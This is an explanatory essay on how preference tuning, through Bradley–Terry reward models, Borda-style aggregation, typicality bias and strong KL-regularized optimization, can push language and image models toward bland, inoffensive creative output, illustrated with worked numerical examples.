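# Why training on average reader ratings favors inoffensive creative work

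## How many readers' judgments become one score

After a language or image model's initial training, developers adjust it so that people, or a model that predicts their judgments, rate its outputs more highly. This stage is called preference tuning. The chatbots that write stories and poems have gone through it, and so have most popular image generators. Readers often complain that the fiction these chatbots write is bland. One explanation is that tuning combines many people's judgments into a single number for each work. When tastes split, that number can be higher for a work that everybody finds acceptable than for one that some people love and others dislike.

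Suppose ten readers each score two short stories out of ten. The first tells of a shipwreck in reverse, from the point of view of a rope. Five readers love it and give it 9, and the other five give it 2. The second story follows a lighthouse keeper who makes peace with his daughter, and all ten readers give it 6. The shipwreck story averages 5.5 and the lighthouse story 6, so a developer who keeps the story with the higher average will keep the lighthouse story, which nobody loved. If the five readers who disliked the shipwreck story had given it 4 instead of 2, it would have averaged 6.5 and been kept.

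The *mean reward* of a work is the average of the values that all readers place on it. A *polarizing work* is one that some readers rate very high and others very low, like the shipwreck story, and a *compromise work* is one that nearly all readers find acceptable and few love. A *camp* is a group of readers who share a taste that another group does not. *Blandness* is the absence of features that provoke strong reactions. It differs from *homogenization*, in which outputs become more similar to one another. A model that wrote the same shocking story every time would be homogenized without being bland, and a model could also write many different stories that are all bland.

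### Collecting the judgments

Developers rarely ask people to score text out of ten. In an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked them to choose among alternatives instead. A language model continued short book excerpts for 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and paid labelers picked the best of four continuations. In one task they judged how positive the text was, and in another how vividly descriptive. About 5,000 such choices were enough to tune a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

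The method took its familiar form with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to a prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. They fitted a scoring model to the comparisons and trained the language model to get higher scores from it.

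A comparison doesn't record how strongly a reader prefers one story to the other. Someone who loves the shipwreck story and someone who finds it slightly better than the lighthouse story cast identical votes. Some interfaces do ask about strength. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on this kind of training, describes early work at Anthropic in which labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale. The researchers still reduced each answer to a choice of A or B before training on it.

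Public votes can replace paid labelers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a short story and other users upvote the ones they like. It dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and kept pairs in which the vote totals differed clearly. It also required the more popular story to have been posted later, so that a longer time on the site could not explain its lead. This left 43,827 training pairs. Each pair reduces many users' votes to which story got more of them, and leaves out who voted for what.

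### Fitting one score to the choices

A *reward model* turns such choices into a single number for each output. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that returns a score. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two outputs for the same prompt, r(y) is the score of output y, exp is the exponential function, and P(y₁ ≻ y₂) is the probability that a person prefers y₁. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

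Training starts from arbitrary scores and corrects them. For each recorded choice, the reward model's loss is −log P(y_w ≻ y_l), where y_w is the output the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. If the model gave the preferred output an 88% chance of winning, the loss is 0.13; if it gave a 12% chance, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all pairs. The best Bradley–Terry model that Fein and colleagues trained agreed with the Reddit vote on 78% of story pairs that were not in its training data.

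### Raising the score

Once the reward model exists, developers train the generator to write things that score well. They do not let it chase the score without limit. The usual goal is to find the model π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π(y) is the probability that the tuned model writes y in response to the prompt, and π_base(y) is the same probability for the *base model*, the model before preference tuning. In practice, the base model has often already learned to imitate example answers. E[r(y)] is the average score of the tuned model's outputs. The remaining term is the *KL penalty*. KL(π ‖ π_base) is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over those same outputs. It equals zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model.

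Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people judged, and a generator that strays far from such text may produce nonsense that scores well. In their tasks, the penalty kept the continuations coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. It also preserves some variety, because a model without the penalty would maximize its score by writing the same highest-scoring output every time.

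If π may be any distribution whatever, the problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The tuned model's probability for each possible output is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. In this idealized form, tuning reweights what the base model could already write, so a story that the base model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however much readers would have loved it.

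The exponential makes β matter a great deal. Take two stories that the base model is equally likely to write, and let one lead the other by half a point, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means that about 62% of choices go its way. With β at 1, the tuned model writes the leading story 1.65 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it writes it about 148 times as often. A modest majority among readers has become near-certainty in the output. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the same point about errors: a slight mistake in how the score combines people's judgments can become a large one after tuning. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value moves their model further from the base.)

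### What happens to the reader

The reward model takes in a prompt and an output y and returns one score, r(y), regardless of which reader made the judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information such as the reader's identity "hidden context" because it affects the judgments but is never given to the reward model. They write u(y, z) for the value that reader z places on output y, so the mean reward of y is the average of u(y, z) over all readers. A model fitted to numerical ratings would recover that average, but one fitted to comparisons may not. In their analysis, the model fitted to comparisons ranks outputs by Borda score, the probability that a random reader prefers the output to a random alternative.

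As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the standard method treats the people who give judgments as interchangeable, each offering a noisy report of one true score, so it treats disagreement as noise. If five of the ten readers choose the shipwreck story and five choose the lighthouse story, the observed probability of choosing either is 50%, and on that evidence alone the formula gives the stories equal scores. Ten readers who could not tell two dull stories apart and chose by tossing a coin would, on average, produce the same split.

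More data of the same kind does not separate these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when people differ, no finite number of choices between two outputs can identify the underlying groups with different tastes. Identifying them requires each person to rank at least three outputs.

Still, it is reasonable to treat some disagreement as noise. When Ziegler and colleagues tested themselves on their own labeling tasks, they agreed on the best of four options only about 60% of the time, even though they shared an understanding of what they were looking for. (Random guessing would have given 25%.) People are inconsistent, especially when choosing between similar texts. The InstructGPT researchers found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers predicted the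 choices of others almost as well, with 69.6% accuracy against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. But OpenAI had screened these labelers and given them detailed instructions, and most of the prompts did not involve fiction. The same researchers cautioned that, where people disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so they had little way to see which outputs divided people.

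### Variants of the method

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, and it uses the exact solution above in reverse. If tuning turns scores into probabilities, then the probabilities of the tuned model imply scores:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train it directly on the recorded choices, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. This is simpler and takes less computation, but it makes the same assumption that each output has a single implied score, regardless of who reads it.

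Human comparisons are expensive (Lambert puts even a small contract at around $500,000), so many teams use an AI model as the judge instead of human readers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its language model Kimi K2, it had the model compare its own pieces of creative writing in pairs and rank them against written criteria, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The company had first used existing preference datasets to teach the model to judge.

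Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, trained a reward model for stories on roughly 100,000 pairs. In only about 6,000 of those pairs, they ranked two human-written stories by how many people had read them. For about 40,000 more, they assumed that the better story was the one written by a human, or by a model with a human version to guide it. A language model picked the better story in the rest. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ask whose taste a language-model judge applies, since creative writing has no answer key to check it against.

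Image generators follow the same pattern. Midjourney shows users several pictures for each request, and Lambert describes how companies like it train on the pictures people select. Lee, Millon and colleagues observe in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that many image systems "have converged toward a narrow set of default aesthetics" as developers pursued reliability. Broad feedback helps with anatomy or legible lettering, where there is a right answer. But Krea thought it harmful to mix the taste of someone who loves high-fashion photography with that of someone who wants minimalist drawings, according to an earlier statement quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025).

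### Three positions

According to the averaging account, tuning favors bland work because a single score for all readers tends to rank compromise works above polarizing ones. On the rival account, the blandness has other causes, including *typicality bias* (people's tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text even when quality is equal), flaws in reward models, and tuning too hard toward whatever the score favors. A third position is that work most readers like is not a failure. Fein and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that creative tastes converge, citing the similar reading lists of university writing programs.

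## The averaging account: compromise works beat polarizing ones

The idea that pleasing everyone produces bland work is older than language models. Paul Klein, who ran audience measurement at the American television network NBC, set out a version of it in *TV Guide* in 1971. Klein argued that people decide to watch television before they decide what to watch, then change channels until they reach something that doesn't put them off. A network therefore does better by offending few viewers than by delighting many, and Klein called the resulting kind of show the "least objectionable program". In the 1990s the artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid tried polling as a way to make paintings. They had a marketing firm ask Americans which colors, sizes, subjects and styles they liked, and they put the popular answers on one canvas. *America's Most Wanted* is roughly the size of a dishwasher and shows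 a lake, since 49% of the 1,001 people polled wanted lakes, rivers or oceans, according to *What would you choose?* (2012). It is mostly blue, with people relaxing in the foreground and George Washington standing by. Ross (1995), in *Poll Stars*, an essay for the magazine *Artforum*, called the poll's conclusions "banal" and the art "wretched". Nobody had asked for that combination of things, because each part of it had won its own vote. (The artists said they had expected Americans to differ more than they did, so some of the sameness probably lay in the public and not in the method.)

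### How opposed tastes cancel

A reward model has to score stories that no labeler has read, so it learns which features of a story make readers likely to choose it. Take just two features, strangeness and smoothness, where smoothness means how easily the sentences read, and give each story a number for each, s and m. Half of the readers love strangeness and value a story at 2s + 0.5m. The other half dislike strangeness just as much and value the story at −2s + 0.5m. The mean reward is then

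½(2s + 0.5m) + ½(−2s + 0.5m) = 0.5m

Every reader cares four times as much about strangeness as about smoothness, but the average rating depends only on smoothness because readers' preferences about strangeness cancel out. Training a generator to raise this average makes its prose smoother but doesn't push it to be more or less strange.

Choices between pairs of stories favor much the same work as ratings do. Suppose one story is a point stranger and a point smoother than another. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reader who loves strangeness picks it 92% of the time and a reader who dislikes strangeness picks it 18% of the time. Together the two camps pick it 55% of the time, which implies a lead of only 0.21 points. When two stories are equally strange and one is a point smoother, both camps pick the smoother one 62% of the time, which implies a lead of 0.5. A reward model trained on a mixture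 of such pairs will give smoothness a weight somewhere between 0.21 and 0.5. If the strange stories in the comparison pool are no rougher or smoother than the plain ones, it will give strangeness a weight of zero, because the votes for and against strangeness cancel out.

A weight of zero means that training neither rewards nor punishes strangeness. In the exact solution for the tuned model, two equally smooth stories keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, however strange one of them is. Suppose half of the base model's stories are strange, and every story is either smooth (m = 1) or rough (m = 0). If strange stories are smooth as often as plain ones, half of the tuned model's stories will still be strange.

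But strange writing may well be rougher on average. Suppose 20% of the strange stories are smooth, against 80% of the plain ones, and the score is the mean reward. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of every smooth story relative to every rough one by 148, and the share of strange stories falls from 50% to about 20%. The share falls because strange stories are more often rough, even though the score doesn't penalize strangeness itself.

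Exact cancellation also requires camps of equal size. If only a third of readers love strangeness, its average weight is ⅓ · 2 − ⅔ · 2 = −0.67, and training pushes against it, whereas training pushes toward it if two-thirds love it. Any one kind of strangeness, such as stories told by a rope, probably appeals to only a minority of readers, so training may push against it more often than toward it.

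Real stories have many features that divide readers, like dialect, cruelty, long sentences and unresolved endings. The more closely a feature's admirers and detractors balance, the less it affects the average rating. The average then reflects the tastes readers share, such as a liking for correct grammar and coherent plots. Krea makes the same argument against mixing different people's tastes in images.

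Cancellation alone, though, explains only why a polarizing work ties with a compromise work. In the example above, a strange, smooth story and a plain, smooth story both average 0.5. The averaging account's explanation for why the compromise work should do better depends on what happens when developers collect comparisons instead of ratings.

### Comparisons rank works by Borda score

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an election method in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. A candidate's Borda score is its points divided by the largest possible total, which equals the share of comparisons it would win. For a reward model, the candidates are the outputs in the comparison pool.

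Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs in this order, assuming unlimited comparisons between random pairs from the pool and a reward model that can give each output any score.

The proof is short, and Halpern and colleagues give a version of it. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of readers who prefer y to z, let d = r(y) − r(z) be the difference between the two scores, and write σ(d) for the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives y of winning. The average loss on this pair is

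−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(d) − (1 − P(y ≻ z)) · log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression, as d increases, is σ(d) − P(y ≻ z). In words, it is the win rate that the reward model predicts minus the win rate that y actually has. When training has reached the lowest total loss, a small change to r(y) cannot improve matters, so the slopes for y against all of its possible opponents must average to zero. That gives

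average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r, as the theorem states.

So training matches each output's overall win rate but may get individual pairs quite wrong. If every reader prefers one output to all the others, its score can rise forever without the loss reaching a minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, and the ranking still follows the Borda score.

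Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry found it again independently in 1952. Language model developers adopt a voting rule when they choose this loss. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this happens even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. Tuning then applies the rule to the generator's outputs. In the exact solution, the higher an output's Borda score, the more its probability grows relative to the base model.

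### Rank in place of strength

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a work's Borda score is also its average percentile across all readers' individual rankings of the pool. The mean reward instead averages how much readers value the work.

For a large pool, suppose that each reader's ratings follow a bell curve. A polarizing work lies three standard deviations above the average for half of the readers and one below it for the other half, while a compromise work lies half a standard deviation above it for everyone. The polarizing work has the higher mean, at 1 standard deviation above average compared with 0.5. But its percentiles are 99.9 and 16, which average to a Borda score of 0.58, while the compromise work is at the 69th percentile for everyone and scores 0.69.

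The reversal happens because the curve flattens at the extremes. A work that rises from the average to one standard deviation above it passes 34% of the pool, since most works are near the middle. Rising another two standard deviations takes it past only 16% more. A reader's passion for a work therefore adds little once the work is near the top of that reader's list. The curve flattens at the bottom too, so comparisons also understate how much detractors hate a polarizing work. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that muting extreme preferences can be good as well as bad, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

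They also ran a small experiment with artificial data resembling a choice between safe and divisive works. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half of the population valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Each option's mean value therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best on average. The option just below 0.8 has the highest Borda score, winning about 90% of its comparisons, while option 1 wins 55%. A reward model trained in the standard way on comparisons closely matched the Borda scores, not the means.

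### Four works and two camps

In a small example, readers fall into two equal camps, and each reader always picks the work they rate higher. Of the four works, A and B are polarizing, M is a compromise, and W is a slightly weaker compromise.

| Work | Camp 1's rating | Camp 2's rating | Mean reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 0.50 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| W | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
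| B | 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.50 |

M wins half of its comparisons with A, half of those with B, and all of those with W, so its Borda score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.67. A and B each win half of their comparisons with every other work, so each scores 0.5. Training on comparisons ranks M first, even though A and B each have a mean reward one point higher than M's.

The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these choices are 0.53 for M, zero for A and B, and −0.53 for W. These scores imply that M beats A 63% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and that M beats W 74% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. No set of scores can match all of these choices. Readers split evenly between M and A and between A and W, which would require all three to have equal scores, yet everybody prefers M to W. Training spreads the error across the comparisons, which gives M a higher score than A even though readers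 like them equally often.

If the base model is equally likely to write any of the four works and β is 0.1, the tuned model writes M about 99% of the time. With the mean ratings as the reward, it would write A about half the time and B the other half.

M wins because camp 1's four-point preference for A over M counts for no more than its one-point preference for M over W. Raising camp 1's rating of A from 10 to 100 would leave every Borda score where it was. So would lowering it to 7, although A's mean would then be 5.5 and M would deserve its lead on either measure. Since the choices are identical in all of these cases, nobody could tell from them whether A or M has the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result: no procedure that works from comparisons alone, however many there are, can always put outputs in the order of their means. (The orders do agree under some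 conditions, for instance when readers' disagreement follows the same pattern for every work.)

Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda rule favors "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support", so it selects the response that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarizing responses lower. They call it a classic critique that the rule can favor bland responses over distinctive ones, citing Balinski and Laraki's book on voting, *Majority judgment* (2010).

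The book proposes that voters grade each candidate on a shared scale of words, with the median grade deciding the result. In *Judge*, an article defending the same method, Balinski and Laraki object that rankings hide how highly a voter thinks of each candidate. Two voters may rank the same candidate second, though one admires the candidate and the other hardly does. That is close to the complaint about M and A, but their method would still place A below M. Half of A's grades are tens and half are fours. When the number of grades is even, their rule takes the lower of the two middle grades, on the ground that the candidate with more consensus should lead, so A would get 4 and M would get 6.

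### The part played by the weakest work

M's lead depends on including W, even though all readers place W below M. Without W, A, M and B would each win half of their comparisons, for a Borda score of 0.5.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with colors. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. If the only options are blue and red, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is added, red gets seven votes across its pairwise comparisons and blue gets six, so the Borda rule picks red, even though nobody has changed their opinion of red or blue and everyone ranks green below red.

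Balinski and Laraki give a real example from a 2001 figure-skating championship with nine judges. If only Michael Weiss, Takeshi Honda and a third skater are counted, Weiss led Honda by 10 Borda points to 9. If the three skaters who finished above them are also counted, Honda led Weiss by 15 to 14.

A result that vanishes with the weakest work in the pool may look contrived. Whether it is depends on what developers put in the pool. They usually fill it with a model's own outputs, and Halpern and colleagues observe that such outputs tend to cluster around a few styles, with many close variants of the same thing. Suppose the pool contains A, B, M and three weaker versions of M, which all readers rank in the same order and rate between M and the work they like least. M's Borda score rises to 0.8. The best of the three imitations scores 0.6, while A and B stay at 0.5. A story that everybody considers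 a lesser version of M now outranks both of the stories that somebody loves. (Weaker imitations of A would help A in the same way, so the effect favors compromise works only if the model mostly writes compromise works to begin with.)

M also comes out ahead without W once taste divides into more than two camps. Suppose there are three equal camps and three polarizing works, and each camp rates its own favorite 10, the other two polarizing works 4, and M 6. Two of the three camps prefer M to any given polarizing work, so M wins two-thirds of those comparisons. Its Borda score is 0.67, and each polarizing work's is 0.44. The mean rewards are all 6. With a fourth camp and a fourth favorite, each polarizing work's mean drops to 5.5, and M leads by that measure as well.

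The averaging account is strongest when a polarizing work appeals to only a minority of readers. A polarizing work that half of readers favor can still compete on average rating, but one that delights a quarter of them and mildly annoys the rest will lose to a decent compromise, whether readers rate the works or compare them. The account therefore depends on readers dividing this way, and by a wide enough margin to affect the result.

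### When developers keep only the majority's choice

So far each reader's choice has counted as a separate vote. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems instead gather several judgments on each pair, keep the majority's choice as the label, and treat the minority's votes as noise. Training on these labels changes the voting rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by the number of head-to-head contests they win. The Borda rule, as Balinski and Laraki explain, instead adds up a candidate's votes over all contests. Under the Copeland rule, a 51% to 49% victory counts for as much as a unanimous one.

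The difference appears when one camp is larger than the other, for example when the four works and their ratings stay the same but camp 1 makes up 60% of the readers.

| Work | Mean reward | Borda score from individual votes | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 0.60 | 3 |
| M | 6.0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| W | 5.0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | 6.4 | 0.40 | 0 |

With individual votes, M still comes first. Its Borda score is 0.67 however the readers divide, because its gains against B offset its losses against A. A overtakes it only when camp 1 makes up more than two-thirds of the readers. With majority labels, A ranks first because it wins every contest. Camp 1 prefers A to everything else and decides every contest on which the camps disagree.

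The mean reward also ranks A first, so majority labels correct the error that individual votes introduced here, but for an unrelated reason, as the bottom of the table shows. Majority labels rank B last, behind W, even though B has the second-highest mean and 40% of the readers love it, while nobody loves W. A model trained on these labels would write A for everyone, including the readers who rate A lowest of the four.

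That output has a strong flavor, so most people would not call it bland, but it suits only the larger camp. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would accept this outcome, since they hold that a model should return whatever a majority ranks first, and they criticize the Borda rule for failing to do so. The outcome is a difficulty for the averaging account, which predicts work with a definite character where developers train on majority labels and one taste outnumbers all the others combined. Blandness in such a model would need another explanation.

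When no camp has a majority, M ranks first under majority labels too. With three equal camps, for example, it beats each polarizing work by two votes to one. The prediction for a particular model therefore depends on how its developers collected labels and how many tastes the labelers had. OpenAI had a single contractor judge most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so there was usually no majority vote to take. Its reward model learned from something close to individual votes, and with individual votes M keeps its lead even when one camp makes up 60% of the labelers.

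## The rival account: familiar taste, faulty rewards and strong optimization

If all readers had exactly the same taste, they would all give a story the same rating, and no opposing ratings would cancel out in the average. The averaging account would then give no reason to expect bland work. On the rival account, much of the blandness would remain, because readers may share a liking for familiar writing, training may make a model almost always write whatever scores slightly higher, reward models may score the wrong things, and developers may choose mild prose on purpose.

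### A shared liking for the familiar

Psychologists have found that people come to like things they encounter often and prefer text that is easy to understand. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who judge outputs for AI developers share these habits and so introduce typicality bias into the training data.

Measuring it requires some gauge of how conventional a text is, and Zhang and colleagues used the probability that a base model gives to it. A base model learns to predict huge amounts of human writing, so text that resembles what people usually write gets a high probability. They then split the reward into two parts:

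r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y)

Here r_true(y) is the value of output y apart from its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, familiarity does not affect people's judgments.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which human raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness score. α was 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted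 for correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The base model assigned the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is looser because it doesn't hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 made the choices in one dataset.

None of these raters were judging fiction, so we can't tell from HelpSteer whether people or reward models favor predictable stories. Part of the measured α may also be a preference for clarity, since two equally correct answers can differ in how clear or well organized they are, and the clearer one is probably more predictable. Preferring clarity is hardly a bias when the text is a manual.

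### What the bias does to a tuned model

The effect on the tuned model follows from the exact solution, in which the base model's probability for each output is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). With the biased reward, that factor becomes

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(r_true(y)/β) · π_base(y)^(α/β)

because exp(α · log π_base(y)/β) is just π_base(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the base probability again gives

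π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all outputs of equal true value. Among these outputs, tuning therefore raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales, which widens the lead of whatever was already most common.

Suppose a base model opens half of its stories with someone waking up, 30% with the weather, and 20% with a rope remembering a shipwreck. Readers all agree that the three openings are equally good, apart from a slight preference for the familiar. If α equals β, the power is 2, so each share is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares. The squares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the tuned model's shares are about 66%, 24% and 11%. The rope opening's share falls by nearly half even though readers don't disagree.

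With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7 and the shares about 97%, 3% and 0.2%, but this overstates the bias for anything longer than a few words. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is the sum over its tokens. For a story of 500 tokens, α in the formula should therefore be 0.57 divided by 500, or about 0.001, which reduces the power to 1.01.

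Even so, the bias can matter, because small differences per token add up over a story. If one of two equally good 500-token stories has tokens that are 22% more probable on average, the bias triples its odds against the other when β is 0.1, on top of any lead it had in the base model. When β is 0.02, the bias multiplies those odds by about 300. How much typicality bias flattens a model's fiction therefore depends heavily on how hard the developer tunes, and can't be determined from α alone.

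### Asking for the missing range

If tuning only reweights what the base model could write, the tuned model may still be able to produce unusual stories. Zhang and colleagues tried to elicit them with a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. They reason that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, while a model asked for a range of jokes will most likely give a varied set.

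They asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, three stories in a row had a woman named Elara vanish, leaving a man named Liam beside a cold half of the bed. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a childhood friend who had moved to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the average difference in meaning between outputs was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large with verbalized sampling as with the ordinary prompt. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Verbalized sampling raised the score from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories.

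Much of the base model's range therefore survives tuning, but this doesn't show that typicality bias hid it, because the same prompt might help whatever had narrowed the output. Another of Zhang and colleagues' measurements complicates their explanation. They tracked the diversity of poems through the training of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization. About 70% of the fall came before training used anyone's preferences, so neither a shared bias in people's choices nor the averaging of those choices can explain that part.

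Training a model to imitate example answers doesn't have to make its output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this training moves a model's diversity toward that of the examples, whether it starts higher or lower, and that some models end up more varied than their examples. A large drop in diversity at this stage may just mean that the example answers were very similar.

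### Small leads and strong optimization

Typicality bias gives familiar work a small lead, and the weight β determines how much tuning amplifies it. With β at 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplied a story's odds by about 148. With β at 0.02, a lead of 0.1 points has the same effect, since 0.5/0.1 and 0.1/0.02 are both 5. At a lead of 0.1 points, people choose the leading story only 52.5% of the time.

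GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take a β of 0.001, which they describe as common. The same lead of 0.1 then makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model returns only a few of the outputs it could give, and many have blamed it on poor training methods. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, with settings like these, a developer with unlimited computing power and a flawless training method would still end up with a model that writes essentially one thing, since that is what the objective asks for. (Only the ratio of the lead to β matters, so a value of β means little unless one also knows how widely the scores are spread.)

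Equal scores don't help rare work either, because outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the base model. If the base model produced one strange story for every hundred plain ones, and all of them get the same reward, no choice of β will change that ratio.

In practice, training can do worse than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, and gave full reward for both. Across many values of β and many repetitions, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. The exact solution would have kept some of each, so the training process itself must narrow the output.

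Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider training that only maximizes the average reward. If p₁ and p₂ are the current probabilities of two outputs, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts by which their rewards exceed the current average, then

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Suppose a model writes one good story 50% of the time, another equally good story 30% of the time, and a worthless one the other 20%. The good stories earn 1 and the worthless one 0, so the average is 0.8 and each good story beats it by 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. That is positive, so the more common story pulls further ahead, even though the two are equally good. Because the model writes that story more often, training reinforces it more, which makes the model write it even more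 often.

A KL penalty counteracts this, and a large enough β can keep the ratio near its starting value. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's RLHF Book course shows a training run of the open model OLMo 2 with β set to zero, though the reward in that run was based on checkable answers rather than anyone's taste.

Concentration also appears where taste plays no part. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked tuned models to choose among options with equal probability. The models could describe the right distribution, but more than 94% of their calls returned the same option. Readers presumably have no favorite among arbitrary options, so the models had no average preference to follow.

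It is less certain how far this carries over to creative work. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model against a general-purpose reward model and tested it on open-ended questions. After standard training, variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 on one measure, while variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497 on another. The model was still far from repeating a single answer. Developers usually stop training well before the model reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

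The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests why testers miss the narrowing. Tuning makes the typical single output look better, and the lost variety shows up only across many outputs. A reader comparing two stories can't tell that the previous fifty also had a character named Elara. Even if every reader wanted variety, the reward model couldn't learn that preference from comparisons of one pair at a time.

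Strong optimization by itself explains why a model's stories are repetitive, but not why they are bland. If the shipwreck story had the highest score, the tuned model would repeatedly write about talking ropes, which would not be inoffensive. Something else has to give the mild story the highest score. That could be typicality bias, or it could equally be Borda scoring, which favors compromise works. β then magnifies the mild story's lead, whatever caused it.

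### Scores that miss what readers like

Both accounts so far rest on the assumption that the reward model's scores accurately reflect readers' judgments. If the scores barely track what readers like, tuning doesn't maximize readers' average rating, and the arithmetic of averages is irrelevant.

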